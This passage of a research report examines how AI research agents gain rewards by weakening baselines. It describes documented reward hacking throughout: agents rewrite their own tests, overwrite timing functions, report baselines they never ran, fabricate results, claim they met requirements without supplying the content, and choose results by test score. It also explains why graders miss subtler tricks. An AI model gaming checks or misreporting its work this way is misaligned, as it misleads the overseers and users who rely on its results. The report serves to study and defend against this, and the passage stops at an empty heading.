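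*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that could edit the tests for their own code. At first the models rewrote the tests in many of their attempts, but their solutions usually failed the rewritten tests too. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests in a different way. Neglecting a baseline is easier than rewriting tests, since it usually works the first time.

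However, selecting agents by a score need not make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software and kept versions with better grades. On 38 kernel cases outside the grading benchmark, the share with reward hacking fell from 55% in the first version (about 21 cases) to 32% in a later one (about 12). The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the grade was not a margin that the agents controlled.

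### Would the habit carry over to other tasks?

Models that learn to exploit one set of coding tasks often exploit others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then measured hacking on tasks outside the training set. Some of the models had first received character training, meant to give them rules or values to follow, but this did not prevent the hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that learned hacking persisted on harder programming problems, though at lower rates.

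Reward hacking can even spread between kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The model's role was to find exploits, so these figures may be higher than for an ordinary agent.

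All these tests still gave the model something to exploit, such as a faulty test or a judge that favored agreement, so they don't show whether an agent trained on margins would neglect baselines when it had nothing to gain by it. That seems plausible, because training would have changed how the agent normally sets up a comparison, and it would use the same routine for a user who only wanted to know which method was better. An experiment could check this by training one group of agents on margins and another on raw scores, then asking both for a comparison with no reward and counting how many trials each group gives the baseline.

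### Would a grader who reads the code stop it?

Graders can catch crude tampering. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) using run-time checks and a language model that read the code. The most common trick was computing at lower precision than the task required. In 134 cases, the agent's code replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times.

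Some safeguards protect the baseline directly. The testing software in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) restores the required numerical settings before it times the reference program. Otherwise, an agent's kernel could change those settings to slow the reference down and look faster by comparison.

Subtler ways of getting a weak baseline are harder to catch by reading code, because each line is correct. The grader can object to an old comparator only if it knows of a better one. To object to a default learning rate, it needs some reason to think another would do better, and it can't be sure without running the experiment.

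A grader could at least compare the number of trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends stating the tuning budget, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm. If the logs are complete, a split of 99 to 1 is easy to see. But even if the grader requires equal numbers, the agent can still gain by giving the baseline a poor search range. In the example above, if that range lowers the baseline's average score from 80 to 76, its expected best of 50 trials is 80.5, and the margin is 4 points even though both sides get the same number of trials.

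Checks that look for sudden changes may also miss gradual neglect of the baselines. *CUDA-L1* has a second model inspect the code when the reward jumps significantly. An agent that tuned its baselines slightly less with each update might never trigger this inspection, because moving the first few tuning trials away from the baselines would barely change the margin.

If the grader's opinion is part of the reward, the agent can learn to influence it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model judged scientific answers against a list of requirements. One of the models trained on these judgments learned to claim that its answers met the requirements without supplying the content. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers with an instruction to give no credit for the claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

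A research agent could similarly learn to write that the baseline received careful tuning. The stricter instruction helped in the science test because a grader could tell from the answer that content was missing. But a grader can't tell from the report or the code how many points a baseline lost to poor tuning, and would have to rerun the baseline with a proper search. If the reward then used the grader's score for the baseline, the agent would no longer gain by weakening its own baseline.

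## Do research agents already compare against weak baselines?

Research agents often compare their methods with weak baselines, even when nobody rewards them for a large margin. The largest audit so far found missing comparisons or related faults in 374 of 800 agent runs, though this is only a rough guide to how often the baselines were weak. Smaller audits have found agents that preferred outdated baselines, reported baselines they had never run, or tested their own methods on different data from the baseline.

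### Faulty comparisons in 800 runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on the same 100 research tasks. Each agent consisted of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The tasks came from published papers in seven sciences, and the agents weren't given the papers' conclusions. Seventy tasks were open questions with no score to measure progress, and the other 30 had a numerical target, such as the best published score. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with a four-hour limit.

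Human experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they saw into 45 kinds. A judge built on another model, Claude Opus 5, then examined the code, logs, data and report from every run. One of the 45 kinds, "baseline and ablation deficit", means that the agent left out strong baselines or did not run proper ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes.

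| Model | Harness | Runs with the deficit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 46 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 36 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 36 |

The total of 374 is 46.8% of all runs. In another 163 runs, the judge raised the problem but qualified it. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 could be due to chance, since each model had only 100 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over the lowest two models is too large to be due to chance, but it was the only model run in Gemini CLI, so the harness may be partly responsible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

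In one of the flagged runs, MiniMax M3 compared LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, with an LSTM on an hourly forecasting task. LightGBM's average error was 5.95% and the LSTM's was 48.79%, so the agent concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. But it had given LightGBM the recent values of the quantity it was forecasting and withheld them from the LSTM. The code included a comment that these inputs were for the simpler model only. The agent then found in its analysis that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input.

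The neglected baseline here was the neural network, whereas in recommender systems and cell biology it was usually the simple method. Tuning the LSTM's hyperparameters would probably not have helped much, because the model lacked information it needed.

### How far to trust the count

The 374 runs include some with fine baselines, because a missing ablation was enough for a run to get the label. One example from Fei and colleagues doesn't involve a weak baseline at all. An agent with six physics problems to solve spent its remaining effort on one where it already beat the reference score, instead of the one where it was furthest behind.

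The judge also had a quota, since an automatic check normally rejected any audit that listed fewer than 28 problems. After a rejection, the judge had to add at least five more. On average it found about 16 of the 45 kinds of failure in each run, so the average kind appeared in 35% of runs. The baseline deficit appeared in 46.8%, but 14 other kinds were more common.

However, some weak baselines appear under other labels. Fei and colleagues illustrate ignored counterevidence with a run in which an agent compared a simple statistical model with an LSTM at forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems. The simple model did 22.4% better, but the LSTM was barely more accurate than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent called the LSTM baseline "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still reported the 22.4% improvement in the abstract.

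In one example of too narrow a search, the agent tried 15 settings of its own controller and kept the best, but didn't put equal effort into a baseline. In another, the agent reported that its image detector was 9.8 times as good as the standard one. Both detectors were close to useless, scoring 0.15 and 0.015 on a measure where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. A run can have several labels, so these two might not be among the 374.

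Three experts labelled 50 runs to check the judge. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts was 0.85, after five rounds of refining the definitions. About 85% of the judge's labels matched the experts', and the judge found about 81% of the labels the experts had given.

Those rates are averages over all 45 kinds of failure. If they also held for the baseline deficit, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the true count would be about 396. However, Fei and colleagues consider the group that includes the baseline deficit less reliable than the rest, because it depends more on judging the agent's reasoning.

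### Outdated baselines and invented ones

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* covers only computer science, where papers are usually expected to compare their methods with others. Three agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5), wrote 117 papers on 13 topics. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the first two models.

The agents had instructions to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, to give every baseline the same compute and tuning as their own method, and never to choose an intentionally weak one. All three still tended to compare with older methods, even when the related-work sections of their own papers mentioned newer ones. The study doesn't report how often they did this, but those mentions show that the agents weren't simply unaware of the newer methods.

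Two of the study's authors checked each paper against the agent's code and results.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Average hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Some of Kimi Code's mismatches were baselines that it reported but never ran. In a typical departure from the plan, the agent left a planned baseline out of the code. Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often called its work a pilot study and tested very little.

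*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, and they could consult the code, logs and raw data. They had to check for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented methods or baselines.

Reviewers flagged an integrity problem in 47 reviews of 39 papers. These problems include invented baselines, but also invented citations, mathematical errors and several other faults, so probably well under 39 papers were flagged for invented baselines. But reviewers may have missed some, especially in the 45 papers that had only one reviewer.

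FARS's planning agent lists the baseline experiments as separate tasks. The system runs them before the main experiments and checks that each task produced complete output. This should make it harder to report a baseline that never ran, but it doesn't ensure that the baseline was well tuned. Reviewers praised the experimental design in 61% of reviews, but their average overall rating was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

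Some agents seem to invent results far more often than others. In the audit by Fei and colleagues, the judge found fabricated results in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two Claude models and in 36 for Qwen3.7 Max. The baseline deficit varied much less in relative terms, from 36 to 64. Similarly, Codex and Kimi Code differed widely on misreporting, but both favored older baselines. Better models may therefore stop inventing baselines well before they stop choosing weak ones.

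### Choosing the test and the winner

A comparison also depends on the data used for the test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research project from idea to paper. They invented a task so that the systems' models could not have seen it in training. A program had to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule.

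Luo and colleagues offered 20 versions of the task, at five levels of difficulty, and asked each system to choose four. The versions' names didn't indicate their difficulty, but each version came with the best existing score, which was higher for easier versions.

In 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four versions on the list, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest level 47.1% of the time when it had access to the existing scores. Without them, the rate was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

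The AI Scientist v2's preference for benchmarks with high existing scores is evidence of poor benchmark choice, not of an attempt to find weak baselines. An agent selecting for a large margin would probably avoid these benchmarks, because they leave little room for improvement. The AI Scientist v2 may have treated a high score as a sign that the benchmark was sound or that the task was feasible.

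A different experiment did produce false margins. Luo and colleagues put wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test data, so a valid method could score at most about 80% or 70%. They told the systems that this ceiling was the best existing score. In 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the dataset or made up its own data, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reader would have seen a lead of 20 to 30 points over a baseline that came from different data.

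Both systems also let test scores influence which result they reported. Each has an internal scoring step that picks the most promising of several attempts. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five attempts each, in which attempts with better training and validation scores also had better test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and ran the scoring step again.

| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
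|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores made The AI Scientist v2 go from never choosing the worst attempt to choosing it about half the time. The reversal would have had no effect if the scoring step had used only training and validation scores.

Choosing an agent's result by test score widens its margin over the baseline, even though the baseline's score stays the same. Part of that increase is luck and would disappear on fresh data, whereas most of the lead from unequal tuning would remain.

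These systems are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which OpenAI replaced long ago. A better model might not use the test scores, but hiding them from the scoring step is a more reliable fix.

### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four problems: poor benchmark choice, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and selection by test score. For each problem they assembled 200 projects, 100 with the problem and 100 without. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare in the systems' own work, so they added those flaws by hand.

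The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% with the logs and code as well. Its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5% for poor benchmark choice and from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection by test score.

Even with the full records, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that did not have the problem. If one paper in five had it, about 60% of the model's warnings would be wrong.

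A model newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash might do better. But weak baselines were not among the four problems, and they would probably be harder to detect than leakage, because an undertuned baseline doesn't require a faulty line of code.

The scores in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also suggest that reviewers miss a good deal when they see only the finished paper. An automatic reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45, and gave human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, 5.42 after weighting for the acceptance rate. Reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs rated Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. They were different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the code and logs may not explain the whole drop.

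### Are agents worse at this than people?

Nobody has yet measured agents and people in the same way. Ritzert found at least one out-of-date result in 67.1% of graph-learning papers, while 46.8% of agent runs had a baseline deficit. But Ritzert compared individual scores in results tables with better published ones, whereas the judge in the agent study looked for missing baselines and ablations across a whole project, in fields where results tables may not be usual.

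A fair comparison would give the same judge a set of human projects, complete with code and logs. The quota would affect those results too, since a judge that has to list 28 problems would find plenty in human research. Without such a comparison, the audits show that agents have this fault, but not that they have it more often than human researchers do.

### Habit, time, judgement or reward

The audits also don't establish why agents choose weak baselines. An agent might run an old method with default settings because it copies old papers, is short of time or has learned to seek large margins, and the record could look the same in each case.

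Agents could plausibly be copying weak baselines from published papers, since language models learn from these papers and many of them use outdated baselines. Copying would explain why an agent cites a new method and then tests against an old one, if the papers it learned from did the same. None of the audits checked whether agents choose better baselines in fields where human researchers do.

A shortage of time could have the same effect, since old methods often have code that is ready to run. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed time limit may have contributed to some failures. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Codex repeated eight of the topics on faster processors, and the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. A shortage of compute is therefore a less likely cause of poor papers in general, but the rerun did not measure the baselines separately. Kimi Code,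 whose experiments were the weakest, did not use all the time it had.

Poor judgement explains some cases, but often the agent recognised the problem and did nothing about it, as with the broken LSTM. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could reject a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would help with baselines that the agent knows are broken, but not with ones it never questioned.

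Reward is the hardest explanation to test with these data. None of the audits trained an agent on its margin over a baseline. Developers had already trained the models in other ways, and some of that training may have taught the models to make results look good. An audit of finished runs can't separate this effect from habits copied from papers. Separating them would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

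The audits also don't show how easily a margin reward would make the problem worse. That depends on how much a single agent's care with baselines varies from one attempt to the next. Some agents are more careful than others on the same tasks, but Fei and colleagues ran each agent only once per task.

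## Does a baseline fixed by the environment designer solve the problem?

A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. The designer measures the baseline's score once, before the agent starts, so nothing the agent does can lower it. But the designer may have chosen a weak baseline. The agent can then tune the baseline method, submit it as a new one and be rewarded for the improvement.

Let b be the frozen score and b* the score that the same baseline would reach with reasonable care. The margin is then

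S(method) − b = (S(method) − b*) + (b* − b).

Here S(method) − b* is the improvement over a well-tuned baseline, and b* − b is slack. In the earlier example, tuning raised the baseline from 70 to 73.5, so the slack is 3.5 points, and an agent could earn all of it without a new idea.

Slack in the baseline does no harm if the designer only wants a better model, since a gain from a better learning rate is as useful as one from a new algorithm. It matters when the reward is meant to encourage new methods.

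### Building a sealed comparison

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version of this design in *Automating ML for Science*. Their test suite, AGENT4SCI, has 20 benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. In a pilot, they simply gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks. The agent gamed the evaluation on 5 of them, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set or by writing the answers into its program. The researchers then prepared each benchmark as follows.

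1. **Reproduce the method.** They ran the best published method until its score matched the paper's within a tolerance. Three benchmarks came without the necessary training code, so they wrote it.
2. **Split the data.** They set aside validation data where the original researchers had not done so.
3. **Seal the evaluation.** The agent worked in a container (an isolated software environment) with the paper, the code, and the training and validation data. The test data sat in another container that shared no files with it.
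4. **Score the result.** A separate agent ran the submitted model on the test data, and an auditing agent read the logs for signs of cheating.

Zhong and colleagues used the percentage gain over the reproduced score only as a measurement, but a designer could use it as a reward.

The auditors caught all five known cases from the pilot and flagged none of the sealed runs, but they might have missed subtler tricks.

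Hiding the test data is not always enough. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan found in *ResearchGym* (2026) that one agent copied result files that earlier runs had left on the same disk. Several times while Si and colleagues were developing their language-model task, models changed the network so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then wrote their own test function, which makes the network predict one token at a time.

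### The slack in two frozen baselines

Si and colleagues' two problems show how much room for improvement a frozen baseline can leave. In one, the agent had to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a small model in mathematics. The agent raised the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The human reference was 68.8%, achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment, so the agent's normalised score was 1.03.

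The winning version used carefully tuned hyperparameters and plain policy gradient, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's limits on how far one update can move the model. Si and colleagues had a language model sort all the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind.

| Model that proposed the ideas | Existing settings only | New code |
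|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.4% | 61.6% |

So the record came from options that the baseline's code already offered. A designer who had searched those options thoroughly before freezing the baseline could have reached the same result, and the agent's margin would then have been about zero.

The search would have had to be thorough, though. Claude Sonnet proposed about 205 ideas that only changed settings, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus proposed about 25 and 19 such ideas and gained little from them. The 69.4% is also the best of hundreds of validation scores, so it includes some luck, but luck can't explain a gain of 21 points.

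On the other problem, training a small language model called nanoGPT quickly, the agent cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, against a human record of 2.1. Its normalised score is 0.48 because it saved nearly half as many minutes as the record did. Measured in successive halvings of the training time, it covered only 21% of the distance, since the record is about 17 times as fast as the baseline, or roughly four halvings, and the agent managed less than one. The normalised score is higher because it counts minutes, and with a slow baseline even the first halving saves many of them.

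Here too, changing existing settings produced most of the gain. In runs of a fixed length, Claude Opus lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.147 by changing settings and to 3.141 with new code. The split is approximate because a language model classified each idea.

### Training on the results

When Si and colleagues trained a model on these results with reinforcement learning, the average accuracy of its ideas on the mathematics problem rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with failed ideas counting as 0. On nanoGPT, the average reward (1 divided by the loss) rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round showed no upward trend on either problem.

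Submitting the baseline unchanged would have earned 48.0% and 0.307, which is more than the trained model's average idea earned.

The model had learned to propose safe ideas. At the start of the nanoGPT training, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either swapping one kind of normalisation layer for another or averaging the weights from several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 ideas were one of these two changes. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had failed to run more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter.

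The reward here was the raw score, and GRPO would have cancelled out a frozen baseline anyway. The baseline's level matters if the designer rewards only the distance above it and gives 0 to any score below it. The table applies that rule to the four attempts from the first example of GRPO.

| Attempt's score | Reward if b = 70 | Advantage | Reward if b = 73.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 4 | +1.51 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
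| 72 | 2 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 70 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 68 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the weak baseline, training reinforces the attempt that scored 72, even though the old method scores higher than that when tuned. The tuned baseline corrects this but makes rewards rarer. If no attempt in a group beats the baseline, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Many of the ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment would have received a reward of 0, since average scores were 25% to 34% against a baseline of 48%.

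### What an agent gains by tuning alone

Zhong and colleagues tested four agents on AGENT4SCI, giving each 12 hours and eight graphics processors per run. The average gain over the frozen baselines ranged from 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least one agent beat the baseline on every benchmark. Most of the changes were standard engineering, such as a different learning-rate schedule or a larger network. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

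To find out how much of the gain came from tuning, Zhong and colleagues ran a control on six of the benchmarks. Claude Opus had the same time and hardware but could only tune the baseline's existing hyperparameters, not change the loss function or the network. The last column shows whether the researchers who published the baseline had tuned it.

| Benchmark | Gain with all changes allowed (mean of four runs) | Gain from tuning alone | Share | Tuned when published? |
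|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% | Yes |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% | Yes |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% | Yes |

Tuning accounts for nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD and about a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains. The 40% for ATAT means little because both gains are tiny.

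The original researchers had tuned the baselines for ten of the 20 benchmarks and left the other ten at fixed settings. Claude Opus's median gain was no larger over the untuned baselines (5.6%) than over the tuned ones (6.2%). In the control, tuning also improved already tuned baselines about as much as untuned ones. A paper's statement that the researchers tuned their method is therefore weak evidence that little room for improvement remains.

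The control also misses weaknesses in the baseline that are unrelated to hyperparameters. On one Mars-Bench task, finding volcanic cones, the baseline used RetinaNet, an object detector from 2017. Claude Opus replaced it with Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. Tuning the frozen baseline would not have revealed that a stronger detector was already known.

PFDelta had a similar gap. The task is to predict the voltages and power flows in an electricity grid. On grids as small as the benchmark's, a standard numerical method called Newton–Raphson gives the exact answer, and the benchmark does not score running time. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent could get a nearly perfect score just by calling such a solver. For a later three-day test, they switched to a much larger grid and penalised slow answers.

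Zhong and colleagues also wrote optional instructions to make the agents more ambitious, and these raised Claude Opus's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1%. The instructions forbid the agent to reimplement the baseline, rerun it with more seeds or tune its hyperparameters. This is harmless here because the baseline's score is already fixed and the time is better spent on new ideas. If the agent had to run the baseline itself, following the same instructions would leave the comparison weak.

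### Four weeks of tuning against three days

A study at Amazon suggests how much work it takes to remove the slack in a baseline. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve two parts of a book recommendation system. One part finds books similar to those a customer has bought, and is scored by how often the customer's next purchase is among six suggestions.

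| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| System already in use | 2.82% |
| Baseline after four engineer-weeks of work | 3.79% |
| Agent limited to hyperparameters and network design | 3.73% |
| Agent free to rewrite the training program | 4.17% |
| The same, helped by two further agents | 6.90% |

The limited agent earned nothing against the tuned baseline. If the designer had fixed the system already in use as the baseline, the agent would have earned 0.91 points without beating what the engineers had achieved by hand. The 6.90% is from the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%, still far above the baseline.

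The other part of the system sorts books into nested groups. Engineers had spent only two to three days on the baseline for this part, which scored 0.348 on a measure of how similar the books in a group are. An agent that could change only hyperparameters and network design roughly doubled the score, to 0.691.

The contrast fits the idea that a quickly built baseline leaves more room for improvement, but other differences could explain part of it. Each experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second, so the agent working on the first had fewer attempts. The second system's score was also easy to game, because making the groups smaller raised it even when the groups became useless.

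### How other benchmarks use the baseline

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, give an agent four hours to rewrite the training code of a research project, then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. The baseline is the project's original code, run on the same hardware with the same limit. Their score is 0.1 for matching the baseline and 1 for a perfect result. Above the baseline it is

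0.1 + 0.9 × (s − b) / (o − b),

where s is the new method's result and o the best possible one. Below the baseline it is 0.1 × (s − u) / (b − u), where u is what a model that knows nothing about the task would get. Chi and colleagues designed the scale partly for reinforcement learning. In 124 of 290 attempts the agent did worse than the baseline or submitted nothing usable, and a reward for beating the baseline would have treated all of these as equal failures.

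They also convert some measures before applying the formula. For a method that shrinks a language model by deleting weights, the error measure was perplexity, which is exponential in the loss. One submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the distance to a perfect score when measured by perplexity but only 30% when measured by loss. The nanoGPT times have the same problem.

Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym from five papers published in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code, left the baselines in and asked the agent to beat them. The score is the agent's result divided by the removed method's result, which makes weak results look strong. In a task of matching images to text, the agent's best run scored 0.963, but the baseline would have scored 0.976 by the same formula. Overall, an agent using GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs.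 In that run it did 31% better than the baseline on one measure and 8% worse on the other.

RE-Bench, a set of seven hand-made research tasks, uses the normalised score. The designers' starting solution gets 0 and their reference solution gets 1.

In *FML-bench* (2026), Zou, Lam and colleagues divide the margin by the distance between the measure's best and worst possible values, and count anything below the baseline as 0. Their formula rewards slack in the baseline at the same rate as real improvement. Counting losses as 0 also makes luck look like progress. If a new method is exactly as good as the baseline and the test has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average margin will be 0.4 points instead of 0.

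| Benchmark | Frozen baseline | Score for submitting the baseline unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT4SCI | Published method, rerun | 0 |
| AI4AI-Bench | Project's own code, rerun | 0.1 |
| ResearchGym | Score printed in the paper | 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the task |
| RE-Bench | Designers' starting solution | 0 |
| FML-bench | Supplied code | 0 |

None of these formulas removes slack. In AI4AI-Bench, 27 of 29 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort beat the baseline for deleting weights, but only 2 of 29 beat the one for supervised fine-tuning. The weight-deletion baseline does no training after the deletion, but the rules allowed submissions to add some. Beating it is much weaker evidence of skill than beating the fine-tuning baseline.

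A baseline can have the same time limit as a submission but use much less of it. In one AI4AI-Bench task, a language model learns to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The original code finishes training in 46 minutes, but the agent's instructions are to write a program that makes use of the 12 hours. A submission could therefore win partly by training almost 16 times as long. Chi and colleagues argue that a win must come from the agent's changes and not from extra resources, since only the code differs, but the code also determines how much of the allowed time a method uses.

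### A published number or a rerun?

Copying the baseline's score from a paper takes little work, but the paper's set-up may differ from the agent's. Zhong and colleagues list the baseline's score under both set-ups for every benchmark, so readers can compare the gains Claude Opus would have had over each.

| Benchmark | Published score | Rerun | Claude Opus | Gain over published score | Gain over rerun |
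|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTPBD (terraced fields) | 57.16 | 69.87 | 73.41 | 28.4% | 5.1% |
| MassSpecGym (molecules) | 14.64 | 16.14 | 17.37 | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| CarbonGlobe (forest carbon, lower is better) | 0.571 | 0.604 | 0.515 | 9.8% | 14.7% |

The GTPBD scores differ because the public test set lacks images from five countries with the most difficult terrain. With the published score as the baseline, an agent that changed nothing would have appeared to gain 22%. The published CarbonGlobe score was too good because the original researchers had used the test data to choose among versions of their model.

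The rerun is the better baseline, since it uses the same data and rules as the agent's method. But its quality depends on how carefully the designer does it, as the many poor reruns in recommender research showed. The published number is still useful as a check. If the rerun is clearly worse than the published number, the designer should find out why before freezing the baseline.

### Ageing and saturation

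A frozen baseline gets easier to beat even if it was strong at first, because other researchers publish better methods and later models learn them in training. The 2.1-minute record for nanoGPT dates from December 2025, and a newer model may have learned some of the tricks behind it. ResearchGym has the same weakness. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that GPT-5 was unlikely to have seen and blocked 160 web pages about them, but blocking pages does not help once a model has been trained on the papers.

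A fixed baseline also becomes easier to beat as computing gets cheaper, because an agent can run more tuning trials. In the earlier example of random tuning, an agent running 1,000 trials can score about 2 points higher than a baseline frozen after 50 trials of the same method.

Other tasks stop being useful once agents reach the maximum score. The original Sokoban code solves 17% of the test puzzles, and five of the 29 combinations in AI4AI-Bench solved all of them. Submissions with perfect scores had dropped reinforcement learning and trained the model to imitate optimal solutions. The task can no longer distinguish between these agents or reward a better method. A stronger baseline would make the reward harder to earn but not raise the maximum, so the designer needs harder puzzles.

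### Before freezing a baseline

The designer can run Zhong and colleagues' tuning control in advance. An agent tunes the baseline with as much computing as later agents will have and chooses the settings on the validation data. The designer then fixes the resulting test score as the one to beat. On TIDMAD, this would have cut Claude Opus's gain from 7.5% to about 3.9%. The Amazon study suggests that the baseline is probably ready when an agent limited to tuning no longer beats it.

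Tuning won't uncover a better detector or an exact solver, so the designer should also test known alternatives, including old methods and ones that don't use machine learning. A maintained public leaderboard is a good place to find them. On ProteinGym, a benchmark about mutations in proteins, Zhong and colleagues started from the top method on the leaderboard. The largest gain by any agent was only 1.1%, smaller than the largest gain on any of the other 19 benchmarks.

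The baseline should also get the full time limit, with a training schedule that suits it. The designer can then submit it unchanged, several times, as if it were an agent's new method. The average margin should be close to zero, and the spread shows how large a margin has to be to deserve a reward.

Finally, the designer should record the date and tuning budget next to the frozen score, and repeat the tuning run whenever a much stronger model or much larger computing budget becomes available.

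## Can a separate party be paid to strengthen the baseline?

A separate party could probably be rewarded for strengthening the baseline, although no published system seems to have trained research agents this way. The designer would reward an independent tuner, a person or second agent with no other task, for making the baseline as strong as possible. In the training pipelines that *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* reviews, the reward comes from running the agent's own solution. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) measures how far an agent improves an initial system, which makes that system a fixed baseline.

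Some evidence supports the parts of the design. Comparisons come out differently when the people running them have no stake in the new method, and a language model can build strong baselines quickly. A tuner can also work on problems the research agent picks for itself, where the designer could not have frozen a baseline in advance.

### Separate rewards for the agent and the tuner

The research agent earns the margin, and the tuner earns the baseline's score:

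R(agent) = S(method) − S(baseline)

R(tuner) = S(baseline)

In the earlier example, a tuner that finds a better learning rate for the baseline raises its own reward from 70 to 73.5 and cuts the agent's from 4 to 0.5. The agent no longer runs the baseline, so it can't regain those 3.5 points by neglecting it.

The designer could instead reward the tuner with S(baseline) − S(method), which would make the tuner and the agent direct opponents. But the tuner could then gain by damaging the agent's method, for example through files they share. Rewarding the tuner for the baseline's score alone avoids this.

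A baseline shared by a whole GRPO group cancels out. The tuner's work therefore affects training only if the reward has a threshold, or if attempts have different baselines because the agent chose different problems.

Tuning the baseline separately for each attempt would add noise to the reward. With the bell-shaped scores used earlier (a standard deviation of 2 points), the best of 50 trials varies by about 0.9 points from one search to the next, so an attempt could earn more only because its tuner was unlucky. Attempts at the same problem should share a baseline.

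### Who moves last?

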